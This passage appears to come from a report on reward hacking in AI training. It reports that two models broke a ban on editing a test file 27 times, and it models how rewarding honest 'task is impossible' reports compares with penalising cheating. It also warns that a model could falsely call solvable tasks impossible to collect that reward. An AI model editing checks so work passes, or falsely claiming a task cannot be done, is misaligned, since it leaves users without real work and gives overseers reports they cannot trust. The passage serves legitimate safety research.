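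The new text also did more than name the violation. The original instructions already banned editing the test file, and two models broke that ban 27 times. The patients' records in the benchmark by Li and colleagues likewise came with a clear rule about eligibility. The new text added a priority and a legitimate way to finish the task. The experiment does not separate these effects, and Ozer and Nti added it after seeing their main results, so it needs to be repeated as a planned experiment.

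Developers can also reward a model during training for honestly reporting that a task cannot be solved. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a simple model of reinforcement learning to compare this approach with penalising cheating and with withdrawing the reward for it. For unsolvable tasks where cheating takes little effort, a penalty alone works only if detection is nearly certain. Suppose cheating on such a task earns 1, the monitor catches half of it, and the penalty is 1. Cheating then has an expected reward of 0.5, while honest failure earns 0, so training favours cheating. If an honest report earns 0.6, training favours the report over any kind of cheating whose expected reward after penalties is below 0.6, including kinds the designer never listed.

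The reward for reporting that a task is impossible needs care because it is also part of the reward channel, and a model can exploit it. On a solvable task where the model succeeds half the time, an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average, so the model will declare the task impossible instead if that earns 0.6. The grader would have to check whether the task is actually impossible, which is easy for contradictions that the experimenters planted but much harder for an ordinary programming job.
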